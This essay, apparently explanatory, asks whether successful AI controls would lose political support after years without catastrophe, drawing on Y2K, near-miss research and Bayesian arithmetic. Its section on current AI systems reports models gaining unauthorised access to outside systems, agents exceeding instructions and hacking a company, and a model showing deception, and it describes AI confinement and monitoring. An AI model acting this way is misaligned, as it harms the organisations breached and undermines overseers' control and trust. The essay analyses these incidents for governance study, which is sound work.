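# The risk of dismantling AI controls once the acute danger appears to have passed

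## The worry that successful AI controls will undermine their own support

For now, the companies that build the most capable AI systems mainly control them. Researchers who expect such systems to become extremely dangerous often propose a handoff, in which governments or an international body take over that control. The laws, treaties, agencies, inspections and limits that come with a handoff form a control arrangement. The usual justification is an acute danger, meaning a period in which a catastrophe from AI seems likely enough to warrant exceptional measures. Governments might never agree to a handoff. Even if they do, and the arrangement prevents a catastrophe for some years, it could then lose support because no catastrophe has happened.

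Suppose that in 2030, after a bad scare, the United States and China agree to limit how large an AI system anyone may train. Each sends inspectors into the other's data centres, and a new agency in each country licenses the development that is still allowed. Ten years go by without a catastrophe. The inspections cost billions of dollars a year, medical researchers complain that the limits hold back new drugs, and chip makers have lost a large market. At a budget hearing in 2040, a legislator who was still at school when the two governments signed asks the head of the agency to name one disaster it has prevented. The head of the agency cannot name one, but the agency's records might well look the same whether it had prevented several disasters or none.

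No handoff on this scale has taken place, so nobody has seen how such a hearing ends. But the worry that it would end badly rests on several claims, and most of them have been tested in the handling of other dangers.

### The argument in five premises

1. **The controls reduce harm.** Without them a catastrophe would be more likely. Earlier preventive campaigns bear on this, especially where some countries prepared and others did not.
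2. **The public sees harm and does not see the counterfactual**, meaning what would have happened without the controls. Near misses, events that could have caused great harm but did not, are a good test, since people can take them as warnings or as reassurance.
3. **Support follows perceived danger.** As people feel safer they become less willing to pay. The evidence lies in opinion surveys and in the budgets that governments pass in the years after a disaster.
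4. **The controls need continuing support.** Western governments let their Cold War export controls go once the Soviet threat had faded, which fits the premise. Preventive arrangements that have lasted for decades with little public attention count against it.
5. **The underlying danger remains.** Here the evidence is mostly technical: how easily someone could build a dangerous system after another ten years of progress. The history of controls that outlived their purpose is a reminder that this premise can be false.

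If all five hold, effective controls wear away the support they depend on, and governments may lift them while the danger is still there.

The premises about perception, support and dependence on support are reasons to expect that the controls will be removed. Whether removing them would be a mistake depends on the other two premises. If the controls never did much, or if the danger has ended, repeal does little harm and the legislator at the hearing has done the public a service.

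Support can also fade when the controls haven't worked. To a committee overseeing them, ten years of luck would look the same as ten years of successful prevention, and would presumably have the same effect on the budget. The political part of the argument could therefore be right even if the controls were useless. Showing that the loss of support is unwise takes a separate argument.

Political scientists have studied a similar process. Most research on policy feedback, the way a policy changes the politics around it, concerns programmes that build their own support, as a pension scheme creates pensioners who vote to keep it. *When Policies Undo Themselves* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2014) instead describes three ways a policy can erode its support: organised interests suffer unforeseen losses, politicians strategically exploit voters' dislike of losses, and new alternatives to the policy appear.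 These could all affect AI controls, but none of them starts from the policy's success. The distinctive claim about AI controls, that their benefits would be invisible when they were largest, therefore needs separate evidence.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, groups six speakers under the argument that people do not grasp the danger viscerally and that the absence of a past catastrophe breeds complacency. They argue that the problem then worsens until fewer solutions remain. That six speakers make this argument is not evidence that complacency sets in. They were also describing the world before any handoff, but if the absence of a catastrophe can keep governments from adopting controls, it could plausibly help lead them to drop controls later.

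### Two paradoxes and a prophecy

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger exaggerated because preparation kept the harm small. For example, when a levee keeps a town dry for decades, residents come to think the land isn't prone to flooding, even though the levee is what kept it dry, and developers build on the floodplain.

Many writers call this the prevention paradox, particularly since the COVID-19 pandemic, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that name in 1981 for something else. He meant that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. Seat belts save many lives in a large country, yet almost everyone who buckles up on a given morning would have arrived safely anyway. A driver can know exactly what seat belts do and still correctly conclude that the expected personal gain is small.

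Rose's paradox still matters for AI controls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controls cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill one person in ten from 1% to 0.5%. In a world of eight billion people, that would avert four million expected deaths a year, making the controls one of the best policies in history. For any one person, the yearly chance of dying in the catastrophe would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But the same person may pay somewhat higher taxes and wait longer for a better medicine every year, whether or not a catastrophe was on its way. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026), a recent restatement of Rose's argument, concludes that public support for this kind of measure may be weak even when the measure is a good one.

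So even a fully informed public, free of the preparedness paradox, might not fight very hard for the controls. The benefit of AI controls is also harder to see than that of seat belts. Road deaths are numerous and largely independent of one another, so a safety measure's effect shows up in the yearly statistics, and officials can point to the decline. A single worldwide catastrophe either happens or does not, and in the invented example, the most likely record of the next ten years contains no catastrophe whether or not the risk is halved.

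Rose also saw some reason for hope, because health campaigns have to keep persuading individuals only until the new behaviour becomes normal and the industries that supply them adapt. After that, the habit takes little effort to maintain. If AI developers came to treat licensing the way airlines treat maintenance checks, the controls might survive a good deal of public indifference. This is perhaps the best general reason to doubt the fourth premise, though a habit among companies does not by itself determine what two rival governments will do.

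A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that prevents what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah tells Nineveh that it will fall, the inhabitants repent, and the city stands. Warnings about AI would be self-defeating in the same way if they led to controls that averted the catastrophe. The preparedness paradox arises when people then wrongly conclude that the warnings were baseless.

That conclusion also damages the credibility of whoever gave the warning, which weakens the next warning. *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals*, a forum post that applies the preparedness paradox to AI safety, partly blames communication. Its example is the year 2000 computer problem, where in the author's view the press covered the fear far more than the repair work, and trust in those who had warned fell afterwards. If that is right, an AI agency could reduce the problem by publishing what it does. This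 is a suggestion more than a finding, and much of the agency's work would be secret.

### Three readings of a calm decade

The legislator's ten quiet years have at least three possible explanations. The controls may have worked, the danger may have been overstated from the beginning, or the danger may not have arrived yet because nobody has built a system that could cause the catastrophe.

The possible explanations for a calm period call for different votes. If the controls worked, lifting them brings the risk back. If the danger was overstated, every further year of controls wastes money and delays useful technology. If the danger has not yet arrived, the calm is hardly evidence, and the worst time to dismantle an inspectorate is shortly before it is needed. A mixture is also likely. For example, the original estimates might have been several times too high while the controls still prevented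 something serious.

People who fear AI most tend to think the danger still lies ahead. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that everyone dies from the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. On this view, we would expect calm before those systems exist whether or not they later turn out to be deadly.

This position is uncomfortable because its holders could repeat it after any number of quiet years. A budget committee should not rely indefinitely on a forecast that no period of calm could count against. Those who defend the position should tell the committee which systems would be dangerous, how far off those systems are, and what would change their own minds.

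The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, has the United States and China slow AI down together and delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems roughly as capable as the most gifted people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that safety during the pause rests mainly on confinement, through heavily guarded data centres, constant monitoring by other AIs, and human review of anything suspicious. These measures would not hold a superintelligence. Several calm years would be decent evidence that they can manage the existing systems, but almost no evidence about the systems that come next. A legislature that ended the confinement because of those years would be relying on evidence about weaker systems.

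A complete halt produces even less evidence than milder controls about whether the caution was necessary. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards extinction as the default outcome of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty for such a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) insist that the world stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. But if the halt succeeds, the dangerous systems never exist, and nobody can examine them to find out how dangerous they would have been.

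*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, considers three dangers: takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. One of these might pass within a decade while the others remain. If the public remembers only the scare that led to the handoff, it may well assume that all three dangers have passed once that scare is over.

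### How long the controls would have to last

If AI controls are needed for only eight years, it matters little that they would lose support after ten. Katzke and Bullock, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2024, offered a way to think about when controls are no longer needed. They argued that people working on AI governance should each state a theory of victory, made up of an endgame and a strategy. The endgame is the situation they want to reach. The strategy is a plausible account of how to reach it that tells people what to do and does not simply rely on getting lucky.

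They want the endgame to be existential security, a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment stays negligible over a very long time. They argue that any existential risk that stays above negligible makes a catastrophe all but certain given enough time. This is their reply to the objection that managing risk is a continual process and that no risk ever becomes negligible.

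If the chance of catastrophe in each year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an earlier post by Katzke, gives the example of a 1% yearly risk over a century. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe. The expected time to failure, meaning the average wait until a catastrophe, is 1/p, or 100 years in this example.

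| Yearly risk | Expected time to failure | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 20 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 9.6% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 2.0% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Almost nobody would knowingly accept a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, yet at that rate a decade would pass without one about nine times in ten. This causes political trouble because legislatures judge the risk on a decade, although it builds up over a century.

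Convergence Analysis counts something as secure only if its expected time to failure is "several hundreds or thousands of years". The lower end of that range seems too lenient, since an expected time of 500 years still leaves a nearly one-in-five risk of failure within a century.

In an earlier post, Katzke also argues that the yearly risk should keep falling, not merely settle at a low level. This makes a large difference. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the total risk stays a little under 10%, however long one waits. A reader of the post objected that a constant risk would be fine if it were low enough, for example if the expected time to failure were many millions of years. That seems mathematically right, but it is hard to see how anyone would confirm so low a figure in practice. A government can at least ask whether the sources of danger are shrinking.

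Exceptional controls therefore need to last only until something else keeps the risk low. Convergence Analysis discusses three possible endgames, which depend on political support to very different degrees. An indefinite moratorium on AI beyond some threshold needs permanent support from governments. An "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI system or AI-equipped agency with the power to enforce the rules, would no longer need that support. This independence is attractive but also dangerous, because a mistake in the leviathan's construction might be impossible to undo. Under defensive acceleration, governments steer research so that protective uses of AI stay ahead of harmful ones. This would reduce the danger itself, but someone would have to keep steering the research.

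People who have drafted plans for AI controls think the controls may be needed for decades. *A Narrow Path*, written by staff of the campaign group ControlAI, begins with national measures meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then adds international institutions designed not to collapse over time. The MIRI drafters want a halt of "potentially decades". They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe, and they would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early than prepare for a short one and have to extend it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, likewise say that gaining the confidence needed to resume development could take decades of dedicated research. After 20 years, or five American presidential terms, many of the officials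 who lived through the original scare would have retired, and many voters would have no memory of it.

The AI Futures Project wants to move faster. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Part of the reason for hurrying is political. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. Astral Codex Ten cites the START and New START treaties on nuclear arms, which together lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let New START expire in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which broke down much sooner. It concludes that the two governments should get what they want out of the deal within a decade or two.

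This approach assumes that support for the controls will stay fragile and plans around that, but this imposes a deadline. If making superintelligence safe takes forty years and the plan allows fifteen, the governments would have to choose between extending a deal that has lost some of its support and going ahead unprepared.

The MIRI drafters concede that their agreement may not last as long as necessary, but the threats they single out are countries that stay outside it and members that run secret projects. *A Narrow Path* similarly focuses on geopolitical rivalry and rogue developers. Inspectors and sanctions address cheating, but they don't address a member government that has kept every promise for ten years and now wants to stop because it has no results to show its voters.

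## What a quiet record does and does not show

If the controls worked well, ten years without a catastrophe would have been likely even if the danger were real. The better they worked, the less those years support the legislator's impression, at the 2040 hearing, that the danger was exaggerated. A small calculation with invented numbers makes this precise.

### Ten quiet years as a calculation

An observer starts out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely. Under hypothesis A, AI is very dangerous and the controls work well, so the yearly chance of disaster is 20% without them and 1% with them. Under hypothesis B, AI was never very dangerous, and the yearly chance is 1% with or without the controls. Ten years then pass with the controls in force and no disaster.

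To update the starting belief with Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of ten quiet years under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With the controls in force, that chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, under both A and B. The observer should therefore still think the two hypotheses equally likely, and has learned nothing from the record about how dangerous AI is.

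Someone who forgets about the controls will instead take A to mean a 20% chance of disaster every year. They will then think that ten quiet years had a probability of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, if A is true. This lowers their probability of A from 50% to 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.904), which is also about 11%. They are now almost 90% sure that the danger was small, because of a record that has no bearing on the question.

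Even this mistaken belief is a weak reason for repeal. If A has a probability of 11%, lifting the controls means a yearly risk of about 3% (11% of 20%, plus 89% of 1%), three times the risk of keeping them. For the observer who reasoned correctly, the yearly risk of lifting them is 10.5%.

Now suppose the controls are leaky, and under A they reduce the yearly risk only to 5%. Ten quiet years then have a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, under A and 90% under B. This time the quiet record is evidence against A, and the probability of A should fall to about 40%.

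| Yearly risk under A with the controls in force | Chance of ten quiet years under A | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 50% |
| 5% | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 35% | 28% |
| 20% (the controls do nothing) | 11% | 11% |

Observers can therefore learn about the danger from a quiet record only to the extent that they know the controls were weak or absent. Biologists could learn from the quiet years of recombinant DNA research because laboratories kept doing the experiments. The same reasoning puts the head of an AI agency in an awkward position. Admitting that inspectors miss a great deal strengthens the case that the danger is small, since the world survived poor inspections. But an agency head who insists that the inspections are nearly perfect can't cite the quiet years as evidence of anything, including that the inspections did any good.

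In practice nobody would know which row of the table applies. Suppose the observer thinks that, if A is true, the controls are equally likely to hold the risk at 1% or to do nothing. After ten quiet years the probability of A falls from 50% to about 36%, and nearly all of that (32 of the 36 points) is the probability that A is true and the controls work. So the observer should become more confident that AI is fairly safe, which favours repeal, but also more confident that if it isn't, the controls have prevented a disaster, which counts against repeal.

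The calculation also leaves out dangers that have not arrived yet, which no number of quiet years can rule out, and it can mislead if the disaster would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short essay, imagines one civilisation that tracks and deflects asteroids and another that ignores them. The second will judge its policy a success for as long as it survives. The essay concludes that people should be very suspicious of neglect that seems to have worked. Philosophers of probability disagree about how far to correct for this effect, but the problem mostly goes away for disasters that leave survivors, who would remember them.

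### What happened with the year 2000 problem

The best evidence about a preventive effort usually comes from places that went without it. The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, allows an unusually good comparison because governments spent very different amounts on fixing the same fault by the same deadline.

In the 1960s and 1970s computer storage was expensive, so programmers saved space by recording years with two digits. They either did not think about the end of the century or assumed that someone would have replaced their programs by then. But many of the programs were still running in the 1990s, and a computer that recorded 2000 as 00 could mistake it for 1900. People worried about payroll and accounting systems, which depend on dates, and about embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, factory equipment and other machines. According to an article in The Conversation, embedded hardware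 with the fault could only be fixed by replacing it. Forecasts ranged from serious economic damage to the end of civilisation.

Political attention came late. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American effort in February 1998, and Britain and Australia ran similar programmes. The Conversation puts the worldwide cost of preparation at around $300 billion, while *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) cites a figure of up to $500 billion. The official estimate for Australia alone was 12 billion Australian dollars, which Quiggin suspects is too high.

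Very little went wrong on the night. Quiggin reports that the worst failure in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that stamped the wrong date. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* reports that an American spy satellite was out of action for a few days and that a web browser had minor problems. Bowditch, an Australian sceptic who followed the government's alert line from midnight, was amazed that so little had happened.

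The Y2K fault was real, though. The final report of Clinton's council, which Quiggin quotes, mentions surveys from before the changeover in which more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches. The public heard about almost none of these glitches because the companies fixed them quickly.

Understandably, many people later called the whole thing a hoax. They had heard alarming predictions for two years and then watched nothing happen. According to The Conversation, some suspected that the alarm had served to guarantee programmers an enormous payday. If the quiet night had been the only evidence for a hoax, its proponents would have been making the forgetful observer's mistake, but they could also point to countries that had hardly prepared and still had little trouble.

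### The countries that did little

Quiggin, an Australian economist who publicly doubted the scare in 1999, makes the most careful version of this case. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, less than eleven months before the deadline, and Italy repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe and most poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. A British task force advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw embassy staff from some unprepared countries. None of those countries suffered noticeably. Small firms and schools that had done nothing also reopened in January with few problems.

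In *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2009) adds that 1999 had already provided a test, because many organisations begin their financial year early. Some entered fiscal 2000 in April or July 1999, well before the repairs were complete. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of all failures would come during 1999, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. That estimate is fair, but a count of zero is weak evidence that a rare and very large failure won't happen.

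Defenders of the spending had two main replies. The first was that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000), published two months after the changeover, argues that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe used less technology and were more accustomed to coping when it broke. Quiggin accepts that this might hold for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more of the faulty code.

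The second reply is that unprepared countries benefited from repairs that others had paid for. Quiggin finds this hard to reconcile with the official story that somebody had to check huge numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia didn't wait for other people's repairs, if that worked for Italy.

This reply seems better than Quiggin allows. When a software company repaired a product for its American customers, its Italian customers could get the repaired version too. In that case Italy also benefited from repairs, so its good fortune cannot show what would have happened if nobody had made any. The same may be true of small firms, which mostly buy standard software. But the reply doesn't cover programs that a bank or ministry had written for itself, and it doesn't justify the last few billions that the English-speaking countries spent, so Quiggin's question about Australia still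 needs an answer.

The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the word "hoax" suggests. Italy did repair its critical systems. Quiggin thinks everyone should have done something close to this, working hard on the few systems that could not be allowed to fail and leaving the rest until they broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". The record is good evidence that this would have been enough and that much of the money was wasted, but it is no evidence that doing nothing anywhere would have been safe.

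Nobody knows how much was wasted, because governments did not try to find out. Australia's 17-page official account of its programme did not compare costs and benefits. The journalist Farhad Manjoo said in an interview for WNYC Studios that the wider effort had put off real problems, but that no one had gone back to investigate whether the money was well spent.

Quiggin's explanation for the overspending is also relevant to AI. A manager who argued for fixing systems only when they failed stood to gain little by being right, and would take the blame, and possibly face a lawsuit, if a system broke. Arguing for repairing everything carried almost no risk, since if nothing went wrong, people could credit the repairs. No one can see what would have happened without the repairs, which helps advocates of prevention while the danger lies ahead but hurts them afterwards, when the public wonders what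 the money bought. An AI agency could likewise take credit for every quiet year, whether or not its controls were the reason.

A worldwide limit on AI would provide no such comparison. If every major country joins, none is left to play the role Italy did, and if one stays out and builds a catastrophic system, the damage would spread beyond its borders. Fix on failure is also a poor policy for failures that nobody can repair, though it remains sensible for the many lesser harms that an AI agency might be tempted to regulate as well.

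### When near misses reassure and when they alarm

Without a comparison country, an observer can still look at near misses. In the calculation above, controls that cut the yearly risk from 20% to 1% must stop a disaster about once every five years. If inspectors could see each interception, then after ten years they would probably have a case or two on file under hypothesis A and none under B. An empty file would be evidence against A, because the probability of ten years with neither a disaster nor an interception is only 0.8¹⁰ under that hypothesis. The probability of A would then rightly drop to 11%, the same figure that the forgetful observer reached by mistake.

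The method fails if the controls work by deterrence. If a company decides against a dangerous project because it expects an inspection, the inspectors have nothing to record. The method also depends on people interpreting near misses correctly, and psychologists have found that people often misread them.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or a near miss that avoided failure only by chance. Participants rated the manager in the near miss about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and they rated the manager of the failed mission significantly differently from both.

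In further experiments, the researchers told some participants about earlier near misses, then asked them to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often. The researchers concluded that Bayesian updating of risk estimates was not the main explanation. Participants felt safer without necessarily lowering the probability they assigned to failure. If legislators react the same way, an agency cannot rely on statistics alone to correct the impression left by a near miss, because a legislator could accept the agency's estimate of the risk and still feel that the danger had passed.

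The effect can be reversed. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with differing amounts of real experience of the hazards.

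Without some prompting, people seem to interpret near misses as reassuring. According to an article published by AIHA, a professional association for workplace health specialists, the research is "unequivocal" on this point, and safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened. The article distinguishes near misses that people attribute to good defences from those they attribute to luck. The same event can often be explained either way, so how people interpret it depends a good deal on who describes it first.

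These experiments mostly asked people to imagine a hazard and choose on the spot. Legislators have staff, hearings and months to think, which may help. But they can't look up the odds of an AI disaster to correct a feeling of safety, as they could for hurricanes, which are frequent enough for the odds to be known.

### The record of current AI systems

AI companies already have near misses to interpret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

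In the search that followed, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. That is some reason for reassurance, but there is also reason for alarm. The barrier had not been there, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August. Until then, the record for that month had looked quiet. How much a quiet record shows therefore depends on how thorough the search was.

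*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) compares these events with a more serious one, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had not had an incident that severe, and Benton thinks this was partly luck. In the terms of the near-miss research, Benton asks readers to see a disaster that almost happened.

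Formal safety assessments also treat a quiet record as evidence, sometimes with good reason. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models as of February 2026 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the company's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests supported it and partly because nobody had publicly reported a model automating any key field of research. The lack of reports is informative here because many people were using the models, and if one could automate a whole field, someone would probably have noticed and said so.

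The argument from a quiet record is weaker when applied from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals at odds with what the developers intended, is unlikely in the current ones. The report also lists as a limitation the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

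In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

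If they are right about the reason, the record has been quiet mostly because the danger has not yet arrived, and it will stop being reassuring as capabilities grow. There are signs that this is happening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

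The clearest example of a precaution with an invisible benefit is OpenAI's decision, announced on 28 September 2026, to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and in some cases accessed government websites without authorisation.

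The model might have done serious damage in its first month, or its users might have put up with a few annoying habits and been glad of a more capable assistant. Because OpenAI did not release it, the public record is the same in both cases, and the only visible effect is a missing product. An investor who asked Jain what harm the decision had prevented would get no better answer than the legislator in 2040 would get.

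OpenAI had better evidence than a quiet record, since it had tested the model and seen the deception directly. Such a test can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one before anyone is hurt, which no number of uneventful years under strict controls can do. The test did not show how much harm the deception would have caused in ordinary use.

### The charge of crying wolf

Some people think the quiet record already counts against those who warn about AI. Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, told a panel at the newspaper's 2024 DealBook Summit that AI safety advocates had a crying wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the panel, said people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

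The historical comparison is weak. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers protested against overhead electric wires after a series of deaths. Both were fears of local harm, and the fear of the wires was reasonable. Credible experts did not predict that railways would end the human race, whereas a substantial number of AI researchers take seriously the possibility that AI will.

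Roose's version deserves more attention, because a false alarm should lower trust in whoever raised it. But most of the prominent warnings were about systems that did not yet exist. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 2023 that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so it is too early in 2026 to call that a false alarm. Critics also tend to treat a call for regulation as a prediction of disaster, but a person can want fire inspections in a theatre without predicting that it will burn down this year.

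Some of the criticism is fair. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, arguing that they could threaten human survival if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower threshold, and no such catastrophe had followed. The public can hardly be expected to distinguish a proposal like this from a forecast when the threshold is below systems that people already use.

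Even well-judged warnings will often look false. Suppose a forecaster correctly says on five separate occasions that there is a 10% chance of disaster. The chance that none of the five disasters happens is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the most likely outcome is that all five warnings look like false alarms. Health officials' warnings about the 2009 H1N1 pandemic also looked false to people when it proved milder than many had feared. The only fair way to judge such a forecaster is to ask for the probabilities in advance and compare them with a long run of outcomes, which isn't available for catastrophic risks.

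Hinton's forecast at least has an end date, 2043, after which critics could fairly call it wrong if it hasn't come true. But if governments limit AI development in 2030 and the limits hold, the forecast may fail because it helped bring about those limits.

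## How support fades as the danger recedes from view

A record without incidents can change how much people will pay for protection against a danger, even if it is weak evidence about that danger. The third premise, that support follows perceived danger, is a claim about how voters and governments behave, not how they should. Past disasters, floods and vaccination campaigns offer ways to test it, because in each, people kept making decisions about a danger as it became harder to see.

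### Two limits that move

In a prevention cycle, spending and rules rise quickly after a disaster and decline more slowly as people forget it. A simple model of the cycle starts with a government deciding how much prevention to adopt. Society gives up money for prevention, along with other things such as civil liberties or economic output. A sensible government adopts the most effective measures first, so each further measure achieves less for what society gives up. The best level of prevention is the point where the benefit of one more measure would only equal what society gives up for it.

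Public opinion may not allow that level. In the model, it sets two limits. The public demands measures below the lower limit, such as a laboratory that can test for new pathogens, and forbids measures above the upper limit, such as keeping hospital beds empty in case of an epidemic, because they look like waste. Between the limits, officials can decide on technical grounds. If the best level is above the upper limit, even a competent government will do too little.

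A disaster that holds public attention raises the most control people will tolerate, the least they will accept, or both. People tolerate measures they would have rejected a year earlier and insist on others that used to be optional. Over the following years, attention moves elsewhere and these limits gradually fall, followed by spending. Some of this decline may be sensible, since a frightened public can demand more control than is best.

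If this model applies to AI, the scare of 2030 would raise the upper limit far enough to allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres. When the limit fell again, these inspections would be among the first measures to exceed it, while ordinary licensing might stay below it. The measures that depend most on heightened alarm may also be the ones that keep the two rival governments confident in each other.

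### Terrorism, nuclear power and floods

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 produced the largest of three well-documented cycles. A study group at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that US counterterrorism spending rose from $16 billion (under 1% of the federal budget) in 2001, before the attacks, to $260 billion (8.7%) in 2008. These totals include spending abroad, so they presumably reflect decisions about the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as well as fear of another attack. Domestic spending, a cleaner measure, peaked at 2.2% of the budget in 2008 and had fallen to 1.8% by 2017.

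The domestic share declined slowly, losing less than a fifth of its peak value in nine years. At that pace it would take about 30 years to halve. The American public's sense of danger from terrorism faded much faster, peaking right after the attacks and returning to its long-term trend over the following decade. So support can fade well before the budget does. That is mildly encouraging for AI controls, although an agency that has lost public support is easy to cut once somebody wants its money.

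The second cycle began on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Radiation killed few people, if any, and models suggest perhaps 130 eventual deaths from cancer worldwide. Even so, by May 2012, none of the 37 Japanese plants that had been active a year earlier was producing electricity, and worldwide nuclear output in 2012 was more than 10% below its 2010 level. This caution made electricity more expensive. Prices in Japan's regions rose by 37% on average over four years, and Neidell and colleagues estimate that as many as 4,500 more people died of cold because of the higher cost of heating.

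Less than eight years later, worldwide nuclear output was back at its earlier level, mostly because of East Asia. The regional figure is a poor measure of whether the Japanese public stopped worrying, because it combines restarted Japanese plants with new Chinese ones. People may also have wanted the plants back because deaths from cold had shown the harm of doing without them.

The third case is flood prevention in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In a 2006 survey, 30% of the city's residents named flood prevention as one of their two main priorities for rebuilding. In 2008, only 2% of its voters ranked preventive measures as their top concern. But the two surveys asked different questions, and it is easier for an issue to be in someone's top two than to come first. Repairs to the levees were also under way by 2008. Interest surely fell, though probably by less than the difference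 between the two figures.

Federal grants for preparing for future disasters followed the weather even more closely. They hit a record in the year of Katrina and rose again in 2016 and 2017, also years with deadly hurricanes. One bad season is a poor predictor of the next, so a government that cared only about future floods would have spent more evenly. The law partly ties the grants to presidential disaster declarations, so funding tends to rise after a disaster. Voters also tend to reward relief more than prevention.

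In all three cases, support clearly rose after the disaster. Its later decline is clearer in what people said they worried about than in what governments did.

### When the disaster never came

All three cycles followed real harm, whereas the worry about AI is about a catastrophe that never happens. The comparison is still useful because the imagined handoff follows a scare, and scares can start cycles too. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sharply but briefly interrupted the growth of American nuclear capacity, although it did little physical harm outside the plant. The Soviet satellite Sputnik hurt nobody in 1957, yet Congress passed a major education law within a year.

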